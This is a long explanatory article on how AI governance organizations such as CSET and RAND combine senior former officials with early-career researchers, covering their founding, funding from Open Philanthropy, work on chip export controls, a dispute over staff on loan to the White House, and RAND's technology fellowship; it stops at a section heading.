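# How AI governance organizations combine senior leaders with junior researchers

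## What the mixed staffing model is and what each side brings

AI governance is the work of deciding which rules, standards and institutions should shape how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the research behind it comes from organizations outside government, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the RAND Corporation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). All four have, in some form, put people with long careers in government or research in charge of younger analysts, many of whom trained in computing, engineering or data science.

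An organization follows the mixed model when it deliberately employs both senior figures and early-career researchers, and has the senior figures direct, supervise or represent the researchers' work. A senior figure here is someone who has a decade or more of relevant experience, or once held a high post, and whose name and contacts give them influence with policymakers. An early-career researcher is someone in roughly the first five years of professional work. Having a former minister on the advisory board who never sees a draft does not make an organization mixed. The alternatives are a senior-only model and a junior-only model, which relies on new entrants with little senior direction.

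### The work and what it takes

These organizations do research, brief officials, draft proposals and train people who later take policy jobs. Briefing requires credibility with officials. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains that policymakers have little time to study any one issue closely. The most effective think tanks win enough trust among officials and their staff to put an idea in front of the right person at the right moment, whereas a good report from someone they don't know may never reach that person.

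Research is more varied. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, it includes working out which policies would reduce the largest risks, judging which could pass and who would enforce them, and forecasting where the technology is going. It also includes technical studies, such as how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of machine learning research, and found that many of the rules depended on tools that were underdeveloped or did not exist. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. When Reuel and colleagues wrote, regulators had no way to verify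 that someone was training such a model. Finding a gap like this requires someone who can read the technical literature.

Drafting a proposal uses both kinds of knowledge. For example, a plan to restrict exports of advanced chips has to fit within the legal powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls such exports. It also has to define the chips precisely enough that a manufacturer cannot design around the definition.

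Other work mostly takes time. *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*, a job page from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives a fair picture of it. The person hired reviews literature and helps write papers, but also organizes roundtables and dinners, plans foreign trips, tracks budgets, takes notes, updates web pages and drafts grant reports. The job requires at least a bachelor's degree. In *Career advice for policy researchers*, Shaan, a RAND analyst, describes many junior think tank staff as part-time event planners.

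Few people can do all of this well. In *Hybrid intellectuals*, the sociologist Medvetz (2006) studied the careers of 1,011 experts at 22 American think tanks and interviewed 45 people in and around the field. He found that policy experts try to be scholar, policymaker, entrepreneur and journalist at once, although the habits of these occupations conflict. Simon Maxwell, a former director of the British development think tank ODI, wanted every research team to contain a networker, an engineer (someone who gets things implemented), a storyteller and a fixer, according to On Think Tanks, a website about running such organizations. He did not expect any single researcher to be all four.

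### Solo stars and teams

Think tanks had to decide how to divide this labor long before AI policy existed. Struyk (2006), in *Managing Think Tanks*, a handbook drawing on interviews and visits at about 30 institutions, describes two ways of organizing research. In the solo star model, an influential researcher works largely alone, with one or two assistants, and usually publishes under his or her own name. In the team model, researchers at several levels carry out a project under a leader.

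The solo star model suits questions that a knowledgeable person can answer by reading and talking to people. Struyk's example is a study of a country's foreign policy, which involves reading a large literature and perhaps some ministry documents, and interviewing members of the policy elite. One able assistant may be enough support, and the star brings connections in government. But a single researcher cannot run a large survey or a complicated statistical study. Struyk also warns that senior researchers are often reluctant to leave a favorite topic when the policy agenda moves on. When the star leaves, the organization is left with little from the arrangement.

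Teams can take on bigger jobs, such as a pilot project on local welfare programs that Struyk says could occupy six or more professionals for over two years. Teams can also share a specialist, such as a statistician, whom none of them needs full time. But the institution has to pay a permanent core of staff through slack periods, and it depends heavily on its team leaders. Struyk knew of think tanks where a technically able leader made subordinates so miserable that good people left.

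Struyk and two co-authors examined ten established American and West European think tanks in the early 1990s. Five used the solo star model, and three more relied on resident staff with outside consultants or associates, which also leaned toward stars. Few used only one model. The Urban Institute in Washington, where Struyk worked, generally used teams but kept some senior fellows who worked as solo stars. The Brookings Institution used mainly solo stars but formed temporary teams for exceptionally large projects.

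Struyk's distinction between solo stars and teams only partly matches the mixed model, because it describes how people work rather than who they are. A think tank full of solo stars is close to the senior-only approach, since its few juniors mainly assist. The mixed model is a form of team whose leader also has standing outside the organization. Without that leader, a team of recent graduates would be close to the junior-only approach. By Struyk's criteria, much AI policy research favors teams, because it involves data collection and technical analysis that a former official with one assistant could not do.

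### What senior figures supply

The usual case for senior figures starts with their access to policymakers. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, reports that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. It concludes that extra effort now does more good if spent talking to policymakers than doing more research. If that is right, people whom officials already know are very valuable, although the number of meetings doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Access can also lapse. In Washington, the party ties that help a former official get meetings under one administration become an obstacle under the next.

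Credibility and judgment are harder to measure. Struyk considers a core of resident senior staff necessary for a think tank's credibility. For choosing team leaders, he proposes a 100-point score that gives 26 points to knowledge of the subject and of policy, 20 to interpersonal skill and only 12 to analytic technique. He admits that the weights are subjective, and he sets them for candidates who already have doctoral training or its equivalent. His reasoning still applies to mixed teams, which can borrow a statistician more easily than a leader who knows which proposals officials will take seriously. Senior staff can also supervise junior researchers, though seniority does not guarantee that they will. Shaan has often seen think tank leaders so busy with networking and fundraising that drafts pile up waiting for their comments.

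Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing*, an article on recruitment, thought that organizations could fill most generalist roles by hiring experienced people and teaching them about AI. They believed a competent senior professional can pick up a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, while professional judgment and outside relationships take years or decades to build. Other evidence suggests the transition is harder. The blogger gergo (2025) argues in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* that employers often reject skilled applicants early because they lack context about the field. Thirteen professionals described in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who averaged 15 years' experience, called entering the field their most complicated career change. These are small groups of people who chose to make the move, so their experience is weak evidence of how hard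 it would be for a former minister or intelligence chief whom an institute recruits by name.

### What early-career researchers supply

Juniors are supposed to bring current technical knowledge. Technical expertise matters more in think tanks than in most congressional jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), but Reuel and colleagues do not link it to youth in their argument. The case for juniors also depends on the assumption that recent graduates have studied or built modern AI systems and that most people with twenty years in government have not.

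Junior researchers also cost less, though the saving is smaller than one might expect. CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead*, a job advertisement, offers research fellows $100,000 to $130,000 a year and senior fellows $160,000 to $190,000. Two research fellows at the bottom of their range cost slightly more than one senior fellow at the top. The saving is larger with student assistants and new graduates, who can also spend whole weeks on a dataset or a literature review when meetings leave their director less time for such work.

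Finally, juniors have most of their careers ahead of them, though many spend those years outside the institute. Syracuse University's *Think Tanks Field Guide* notes that junior staff commonly leave after two or three years for further study or other jobs, because senior posts usually require a doctorate or long expertise. The institute loses people it has trained, but it may gain influence, since some go into government. 80,000 Hours observes that junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into a new administration.

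The staffing question became pressing because a long career ahead is worth less if the decisive choices come soon. 80,000 Hours advises readers who expect the most important AI policy decisions within three to five years to avoid doctorates, which can take six years or more. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, an early 2025 post for student organizers, predicts that AI will take over most safety research before long. It concludes that recruitment is "on a deadline" and tells groups to favor people who could make a real contribution within two to three years. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) makes a similarly urgent case about hiring, arguing that the field should recruit mid-career professionals, who by its estimate need about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. One reader of the 2025 post replied that people with little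 experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and a reader of the 2026 post doubted that so short a course would be enough for many roles. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. The disagreement depends on how much time is left before the big decisions and how much time a newcomer needs, and nobody knows either well.

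### How to compare the organizations

A staff page is a poor guide to how senior an organization's staff are. CSET advertised for one person to head a new team on the most advanced AI systems, and was willing to hire either a research fellow or a senior fellow. A research fellow needed a graduate degree and three years' experience in research and policy analysis. A senior fellow needed five years in senior public-service roles or ten years of increasingly responsible work in the private sector. Either would brief policymakers and supervise analysts. CSET has said elsewhere that its research fellows, who manage and mentor other staff, are generally less than ten years out of graduate school.

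IAPS sets a lower bar for seniority. Its 2025 advertisement, *Researchers / Senior Researchers*, asks for five years of relevant experience for the senior title, or fewer for an exceptional candidate, and one year for the ordinary title. Someone IAPS calls senior may therefore have half the experience of a senior figure as defined above. Salaries don't reliably show seniority either, since IAPS's range for senior researchers, $111,000 to $220,000, extends both below and above CSET's range for senior fellows. The title "fellow" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a permanent expert or a trainee on a three-month placement. Years of experience and posts held are safer evidence of seniority than title or salary.

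There is no known controlled comparison of the mixed model with either pure approach. What an outsider can do is hold each organization's record against five yardsticks:

- Traceable policy influence, meaning a law, rule or official decision that some document or participant connects to the organization's work. This is a hard test. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, said of think tanks judged by whether governments carry out their policies that "most would probably fail most of the time". Even when a policy passes, it is usually difficult to tell whether a particular study made the difference. Testimony and citations show that policymakers or journalists noticed the work, which is a weaker result.
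- Quality and use of the research: whether it is accurate, and whether the people making a decision have it in time. Shaan considers late delivery a very common failure.
- Later careers of staff, especially moves into government or into senior policy jobs. An institute that selects ambitious people will see some of them rise whatever it teaches them, so a list of successful alumni overstates its effect.
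- Survival after a leader leaves. Key-person risk is the danger that funding, access or direction goes out of the door with one individual, and an organization that depends on a famous director is especially exposed to it.
- Independence from any one funder. The largest donor's share of the budget is the simplest measure. It matters for influence as well as for survival, because a think tank that officials take for a donor's mouthpiece loses the reputation that got it a hearing.

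## CSET: a former intelligence research chief with analysts and data scientists

CSET opened in January 2019 at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds new technology for the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the center $55 million over five years. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, a podcast interview with one of the founding staff, described this as the foundation's largest grant up to then.

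### The founding team and the funder's bet

Matheny told Georgetown University that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. He said technologists sometimes overlook the finer points of policy, and policymakers can pay just as little attention to how the technology works. Open Philanthropy had a similar view. It expected governments to make large decisions about AI funding and regulation, and wanted officials to have good advice on them. It also worried that national security officials confused technological superiority with security and so neglected accidents and arms races.

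The foundation named Matheny and seven colleagues in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its page about the grant. Four of the seven had held senior government posts:

- Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, and before that a program manager at IARPA.
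- William Hannas, the lead analyst, had belonged to the CIA's Senior Intelligence Service and had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its open-source branch.
- Jamie Baker, a distinguished fellow, had spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces, the last four as chief judge, and had also worked for the National Security Council (NSC).
- Michael Sulmeyer, a senior fellow, had directed plans and operations for cyber policy in the office of the Secretary of Defense.

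The other three had less government experience. Ben Buchanan was an assistant teaching professor at Georgetown who had written one book on cybersecurity. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had worked in business research and as a consultant to federal agencies. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI.

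In 2019, Toner described preparing staff, students and faculty for important policy jobs as the second of CSET's two main aims, after research and recommendations. So moves into government were part of the plan from the beginning, which matters for the later argument about CSET staff in the White House.

Open Philanthropy also listed what might go wrong. The risks of advanced AI were so poorly understood that useful advice might not yet be possible, and drawing attention to AI and security might bring regulation too early. The foundation considered leadership even more important than usual in a new organization, and wrote that if Matheny left, "we would need to reconsider our support".

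Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, goes further, arguing in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that CSET exists only because of Matheny. Schneider had spent years arguing that competition with China mattered for AI, but funders found the idea too provocative until someone they trusted made the case. Toner's 2019 account gives Matheny less credit. She put demand in Washington first, then Matheny's willingness to lead, then Georgetown's willingness to host CSET, which gave the new organization a name that officials already respected.

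The grant page mostly supports Schneider. Open Philanthropy spoke off the record with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny, and concluded that they found him credible. It thought he combined government experience with concern about the risks of new technology to a unique degree. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy would not have given this sum to a team without him, but weaker evidence that nobody else could have started a smaller center on the same subject.

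### How the work is divided

In 2019 CSET split its research staff into two teams. The analysis team consisted of research fellows and research analysts, who led and carried out projects. The data science team obtained and organized the data that the analysts used. Its members worked from the hypothesis that published papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés contained insights that intelligence agencies overlooked because these sources were public.

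Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the center most needed research fellows, whom she described as relatively early in their careers. A fellow worked out a project idea with the leadership, spent a few months on it and then started another. Most projects were meant to produce a long report and a shorter version, such as a newspaper article. Staff then used the report as a reason to contact officials and offer a briefing. The center also answered narrower questions from particular agencies at short notice.

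When Toner testified to a congressional commission on China that year, for example, the commissioners sent her questions in advance. To prepare her answers, she drew on first and second drafts of colleagues' reports on the center's shared drive. Without those drafts, she might have needed weeks of research.

However, the juniors were not the main source of technical depth. Toner wanted research fellows who could work across both technology and policy, but did not mind if they had learned about AI casually. The data scientists understood machine learning better than most of the analysts did. For harder questions, CSET consulted two non-resident fellows who worked at leading AI laboratories, and it was trying to hire a machine learning specialist. CSET therefore only partly fits the usual picture of a mixed organization, in which young engineers explain the technology to older officials.

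CSET also employs its own translators, which few think tanks do. In a recent project, the center collected almost 3,000 AI contract notices from the Chinese military, and its translation and data teams worked out who was winning the contracts. The largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but most contracts went to private firms and universities without traditional ties to the defense industry. In Struyk's terms, this is work for a team rather than a solo star. Toner told ChinaTalk that a large team can validate results from data on this scale in ways that a single researcher cannot.

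This arrangement produced research quickly. By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that over 70 Georgetown students had worked on those reports as research assistants.

Senior staff do not impose a common position on CSET's research. When CSET asked Toner what she had learned from her predecessors, she praised the practice of letting researchers disagree in public, even on contentious questions. A fellow can therefore publish a conclusion that the director rejects. This makes it harder to tell what CSET as a whole wants, and so whether a government decision was a success for it.

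Some of the influence Toner describes is mundane. A government agency told CSET that one of CSET's explainers had directly affected its decision about whether to refer to generative AI, large language models or foundation models in an important document. Toner did not name the agency, so outsiders can't check the story, but most think tanks can't point to such a specific effect on a document.

### From chip research to export controls

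CSET's best-known research concerned the supply chain for advanced computer chips. It began in 2019, when the center asked broadly what AI progress requires and looked at talent, data and computing power. Its research on computing power led the center to study the machines that make chips.

Toner explained the reasoning in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. An export control is useful only if the buyer cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. Anyone can make light bulbs, so a country that refused to sell them to a rival would mainly hurt its own manufacturers. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. American firms make most of the software for designing chips. Controls on these could slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry and keep the country dependent on chips from the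 United States and its allies.

Saif Khan, a research fellow, wrote much of this work. A December 2019 memo identified points at which the United States and its allies could limit China's access to chipmaking technology. Another paper proposed that allied countries jointly control manufacturing equipment and advanced chips to protect international security and human rights. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) discussed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. CSET reported that Khan testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on American leadership in semiconductors and AI.

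Khan was junior at CSET only by title. According to CSET's *Saif Khan*, he had a law degree, a master's in physics and a decade of experience as an intellectual property lawyer, including at Hewlett-Packard. He was new to policy research but more than five years into his working life. CSET's most prominent example of a research fellow influencing policy therefore supports hiring mid-career specialists more than it supports hiring recent graduates.

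In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced American chips, to chip design software and to manufacturing equipment. The rule also covered chips and equipment that foreign companies made with American technology, as *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains. The resemblance to Khan's proposals is close. Several routes connect the two:

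- Khan himself went from CSET to the NSC, where he worked on semiconductor and AI policy, and later became the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*, a profile from a Washington think tank.
- Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security.
- Buchanan also went to the White House, and the news site Semafor later called him one of the key architects of the chip restrictions.
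- The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, of which Matheny was a member, recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment, as the law firm MassPoint PLLC notes. CSET says the commission cited its research.

These links make it likely that CSET's work contributed, but how much is unclear because no known document shows that the drafters of the rule relied on Khan's papers. Wiblin, interviewing Toner for 80,000 Hours, treated CSET as one of several groups whose analysis led to the controls. The policy also grew out of long-standing US controls on exports of chip technology and the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Officials might have reached similar conclusions without CSET, though perhaps later or with less detail about which machines mattered.

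The influence of the papers is also hard to separate from that of the people. If Khan brought his ideas into government himself, the research may have mattered mainly as his preparation for the job. CSET could still count that as a success, since preparing people for government was one of its goals.

Toner accepts only some of the credit for the export controls. She says CSET's research focused on manufacturing equipment, where she thinks the case for controls is very strong, and that controls on chips involve harder tradeoffs. Khan's proposal for joint controls also covered advanced chips, so the difference is one of emphasis. Toner also thinks officials have neglected the equipment controls while arguing about chips, and says colleagues question why the government has granted so many licenses to export the equipment.

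The policy has since come to look less secure. The Biden administration's last set of restrictions, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses to export AI chips to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The Trump administration rescinded it. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), CSET research fellow Sam Bresnick called the reversal on AI chips the most worrisome part of the administration's technology policy. The center therefore still has staff arguing for controls, but the government is less receptive than before.

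### The dispute over borrowed staff

Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported that he would coordinate technology policy at the NSC and serve as a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). At the White House, he recruited Buchanan, who was leading CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity.

He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits that usually keep paying them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The newspaper obtained the documents through a freedom of information request.

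Some critics see a conflict of interest in the links between CSET's funding, Anthropic and chip export controls. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding at the time. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz, was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic, which raised its first $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan then helped restrict chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the controls.

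Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He said Congress had passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

The documents show that Matheny used the IPA to hire someone from the organization he had just left, which is a narrower charge than the headline suggests. They don't show that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked either man for anything. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the October 2022 rule, so it is evidence that the company liked the policy, not that it had arranged it. The newspaper itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. It also reports a concern that this kind of funding gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates,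 even if everyone followed the rules.

The Examiner connects the case with letters that Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to four federal agencies in July 2024. Cruz, however, was asking how agencies had carried out Biden's October 2023 order on AI so quickly when the White House reported hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. In the letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he suggested that the agencies had relied on borrowed staff, and accused large AI companies of "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". He named Moskovitz, but not CSET, Matheny or Buchanan, and gave no example of a borrowed official who had changed a decision to suit a funder.

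Cruz complained that IPA staff were a way for agencies to obtain talent "at no cost", but the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan. His point about secrecy is stronger. Agencies need not report IPA assignments to the government's central personnel office, so the public has no easy way to learn who is on loan, from where, or who pays. Establishing the terms of Buchanan's job took a freedom of information request.

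The problem is hard to avoid for an organization like CSET. Its founders intended to send people into government, and an experienced director with a White House post is likely to recruit colleagues whose work he knows. By August 2021, former CSET staff were working at the NSC, OSTP and in Congress. Supporters can count these moves as a sign that the training worked, while critics of the funder may see them as evidence of capture. Publishing the terms of each loan would address the complaint about secrecy, but not the objection to one donor's influence.

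### Two changes of director

Open Philanthropy had said that Matheny's departure would make it reconsider. When he left in March 2021, Murdick became interim director, and later permanent director. The foundation had given a further $8 million that January, and in August it announced another $38.9 million over three years for general support. CSET and The Hoya put the increase at $42 million, without explaining the difference.

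Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been a risk and that the new money was "validation funding". That is a fair reading, since the donor chose to spend more after losing the leader it had backed. But Matheny's exit was a mild test of key-person risk. The original grant had almost three years left, so Murdick did not have to raise money in a hurry. He was a former senior official who had worked at IARPA, and Toner, who had worked for the funder, was still there. Georgetown remained the host. The same loss would have been much harder for an institute with one famous director, a one-year budget and nobody of similar standing below.

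The center was less successful at reducing its dependence on one donor. Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.9 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million for the cybersecurity project that Buchanan led, according to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*. Murdick argued that long-term funding gave researchers the freedom to choose important topics instead of working toward short-term deliverables. Such funding protects them from the demands of many small clients, but if Open Philanthropy had stopped providing it, CSET would have had no other funder of comparable size.

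Murdick led the center until September 2025 and now works on AI in education elsewhere at Georgetown. CSET appointed Toner interim executive director from September 2, and by July 2026 her title was executive director.

Toner's rise is only partial evidence that a mixed organization can produce its own leaders. When CSET opened, she had never worked in the US government and was about to begin a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. Asked in 2019 how to be taken seriously in Washington, she replied, "get older". Over the next six years she completed the degree, testified before several congressional committees and ran a multimillion-dollar grant program. For most of that time, she could work beside former senior officials.

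But she joined as a director rather than as a junior analyst. She also became widely known through a role outside CSET, as one of the OpenAI board members who voted in 2023 to remove chief executive Sam Altman. Her career might have gone equally well at another institute. Catherine Aiken is less famous but a better example of promotion from within. She joined CSET as its survey specialist and now directs data science and research.

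CSET's reputation may also no longer depend on its director. Toner told 80,000 Hours that she still meets people who know the center's work on AI and national security but don't know her name. This is only an anecdote from the center's own head, though directors have little reason to exaggerate how few people know them.

### Who worked there in 2026

CSET's *Our Team* listed 56 people in July 2026. Sorting them by title gives these numbers:

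| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Executive director, two research directors and their deputies | 5 |
| Senior fellows | 3 |
| Lead analyst and senior China specialist | 2 |
| Research fellows | 7 |
| Senior analysts, including one data analyst | 9 |
| Other analysts, including three data analysts | 4 |
| Data scientists, engineers and a survey researcher | 6 |
| Translation manager and research coordinator | 2 |
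| Operations and communications | 11 |
| Non-resident and affiliated experts | 7 |

Mid-level researchers, rather than eminent former officials or new graduates, make up the largest part of CSET's research staff. The center has 25 resident fellows, analysts and subject specialists, not counting directors, data engineers and support staff. Sixteen of them are research fellows or senior analysts, three are senior fellows, and four are analysts without "senior" in their title.

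Titles understate the experience of some senior staff. Hannas, who had a long CIA career, is listed as lead analyst rather than senior fellow. The page may also undercount beginners because it omits student research assistants, who were numerous in the center's first years.

Most of the founding leadership has left. Of the eight people Open Philanthropy named in 2019, only Hannas and Toner are still on the resident staff, and Sulmeyer is an affiliate. The founders' contacts and credibility helped CSET raise money and hire quickly, but it now relies much more on mid-career people. Since research fellows also manage and mentor, a new analyst may get more day-to-day direction from someone a few years ahead than from a former official.

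## RAND: a technology fellowship inside an old research institution

CSET's founders could choose all their staff, but when Matheny became chief executive of the RAND Corporation in 2022, after leaving the White House, he had to fit AI researchers into an institution with its own ranks, clients and ways of working. RAND grew out of a research project for the US Air Force and became an independent nonprofit in 1948, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. By 2023 RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and worked on subjects ranging from school funding to nuclear deterrence.

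### Departments hire, divisions run projects

RAND has a matrix structure, in which each researcher belongs to both a department and a division. Departments hire and mentor researchers, and divisions run the projects. Matheny explained this arrangement to Jordan Schneider in a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. Some divisions serve one part of the government, such as the Army or the Air Force, and others cover a field, such as health. The Global and Emerging Risks division runs the AI work.

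For much of RAND's history, its departments followed academic disciplines such as mathematics and economics. In 2025 RAND advertised for someone to oversee five departments with about 900 core research staff and 400 adjuncts. Four still combined related disciplines, such as economics, sociology and statistics. The fifth was for "Research Residents and Specialists".

A student placement shows how the matrix works for a junior researcher. For the summer of 2026, RAND assigned a doctoral student in computer science to its engineering department, to work with the researcher Joel Predd on a project in Global and Emerging Risks, a separate part of the organization (RAND, 2026).

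Project teams change constantly. Matheny said that researchers mostly organize themselves and compete for places on teams, and that few projects are done alone. The leader of one project may be an ordinary member of the next, working for someone who was a subordinate the month before. Matheny gave this as one reason for refusing to hire brilliant people who are unkind, since nobody knows who will be whose boss. RAND clearly fits Struyk's team model, but its ranks are less fixed than Struyk describes.

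Under the matrix, one weak supervisor matters less to an early-career researcher, who can learn from several project leaders and turn to a department for advice. But a newcomer has to find places on projects in a large organization where few people know their work. RAND seems to think the matrix could run better, because its 2025 advertisement for a new head of research staff listed improving it as part of the job.

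RAND also has its own graduate school, the RAND School of Public Policy (formerly the Pardee RAND Graduate School). It offers doctorates in policy analysis and master's degrees in technology or national security policy, according to RAND's *Educational Opportunities*. Many RAND researchers teach there, and its students work on RAND projects. RAND can therefore train its own assistants for years and then hire them, whereas CSET could draw on Georgetown's students.

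The school also gives technical graduates a way to stay at RAND. According to his RAND staff profile, Gaurav Sett took two computer science degrees at Georgia Tech and became a fellow at RAND's technology center, then entered the doctoral program and became an assistant policy researcher. One career doesn't show how common this path is, but few think tanks could offer all of those steps.

### What Matheny said about seniority

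Schneider asked Matheny what mix of junior and senior staff works best. He replied that many research areas need senior, mid-level and junior people on the same project. Senior researchers cost more, so they usually spend fewer hours on each project than junior colleagues do. They often act as mentors, for example by noticing that a new problem resembles one RAND has already studied. Matheny added that teaching at the graduate school makes many of them feel responsible for training the next generation.

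Matheny's argument for mixing senior and junior staff is unusually practical because it has little to do with prestige. In his account, a project pays for a little of an expensive person's time and a lot of a cheaper person's. This works if a few hours of senior advice can prevent weeks of wasted junior work, but it works badly if the senior person has committed to too many projects.

RAND aimed for a fairly even spread of seniority but had not achieved it. Matheny said that the ages of its staff had two peaks. He said RAND hired few people during the pandemic and was now hiring mostly at junior and mid-level. He expected fellowships to help with recruitment in AI and synthetic biology. A shortage of staff between the two peaks would affect supervision, because an organization with few mid-level staff such as CSET's research fellows has to ask more of its oldest staff.

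Early RAND had a younger staff, though how much younger is uncertain. Schneider put the average age in the 1950s at 27 and described an "aggressively hierarchical structure" with giants like the mathematician John von Neumann at the top. He cited no source for the age, and no known published staff count confirms it. Matheny didn't repeat the number, but said RAND skewed younger at first and its staff's ages became more evenly spread after about 15 years.

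The rest of Schneider's description also needs some correction. Von Neumann was a consultant to RAND, according to INFORMS, so he did not head a hierarchy there. George Dantzig, another of its famous mathematicians, joined in 1952 after five years of Pentagon-related work, during which he had helped develop the main method for solving linear programming problems. RAND may well have employed many people in their twenties, but experienced researchers did some of the work that made it famous. The figure of 27 is too weak to support an argument that institutions with very young staff do better research.

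### The fellowship and the gifts behind it

Government clients pay for most of RAND's research. The client chooses the question, although Matheny estimated that RAND persuades the client to accept a better one about a third of the time. RAND controls the findings. This system suits experienced researchers with contacts in the Defense Department better than young programmers with ideas that no agency has yet considered funding.

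The Technology and Security Policy Fellowship was a way around the problem. Matheny told ChinaTalk that fellows would decide how to spend about 80 percent of their time and would spend the rest on analysis for policymakers, which might put them in contact with an assistant secretary of defense or state.

*Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, an early notice on a job board run by the effective altruism movement, invited applications from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them worry about AI. Fellowships usually lasted a year and could be extended by up to two more. Fellows could work part-time or remotely, received mentoring from RAND experts and could join client projects for up to one day a week. A later version of the notice shortened the usual first term to six months, still renewable for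 up to three years, and listed stipends of $40,000 to $200,000 for fellows in the United States.

The title of fellow therefore indicates almost nothing about seniority. One fellow, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*, was still completing a bachelor's and a master's degree at Georgetown and had already done research at CSET. A fellow at the top of the stipend range might have had a long career. Junior fellows also had more freedom than the mixed model usually implies. A mentor advised them, but for four days a week nobody had to direct their work. This freedom is attractive to a talented self-starter but risky for a newcomer who picks a poor question.

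Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, paid for the program. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used to start a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy explained that it had been impressed with his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes a second gift that October, which was almost twice as large. Four more followed by May 2025:

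| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program, research fund, graduate school and a new center for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
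| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund, graduate school and China center |

The six gifts add up to $32 million, but only part of the money went to fellows. For scale, $2.5 million spent only on stipends would support 12 fellows for a year at the top rate, or 62 at the bottom rate. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, shows that the last gift had four uses.

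Matheny could spend each gift at his discretion, without the foundation approving individual projects. Chief executives of contract research organizations rarely have this freedom. The arrangement also created a key-person risk, because Open Philanthropy had praised Matheny's record when it explained the gifts, and a successor could not assume that they would continue.

RAND as a whole would easily survive losing Open Philanthropy as a donor. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, about 71 percent of it from US federal agencies. Even in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave $16 million, its gifts were less than 5 percent of RAND's revenue. The AI work is more vulnerable, since RAND says donors support much of the research at its AI center. RAND's other donors in 2025 included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but RAND does not publish each donor's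 share of the center's budget.

### From TASP to CAST

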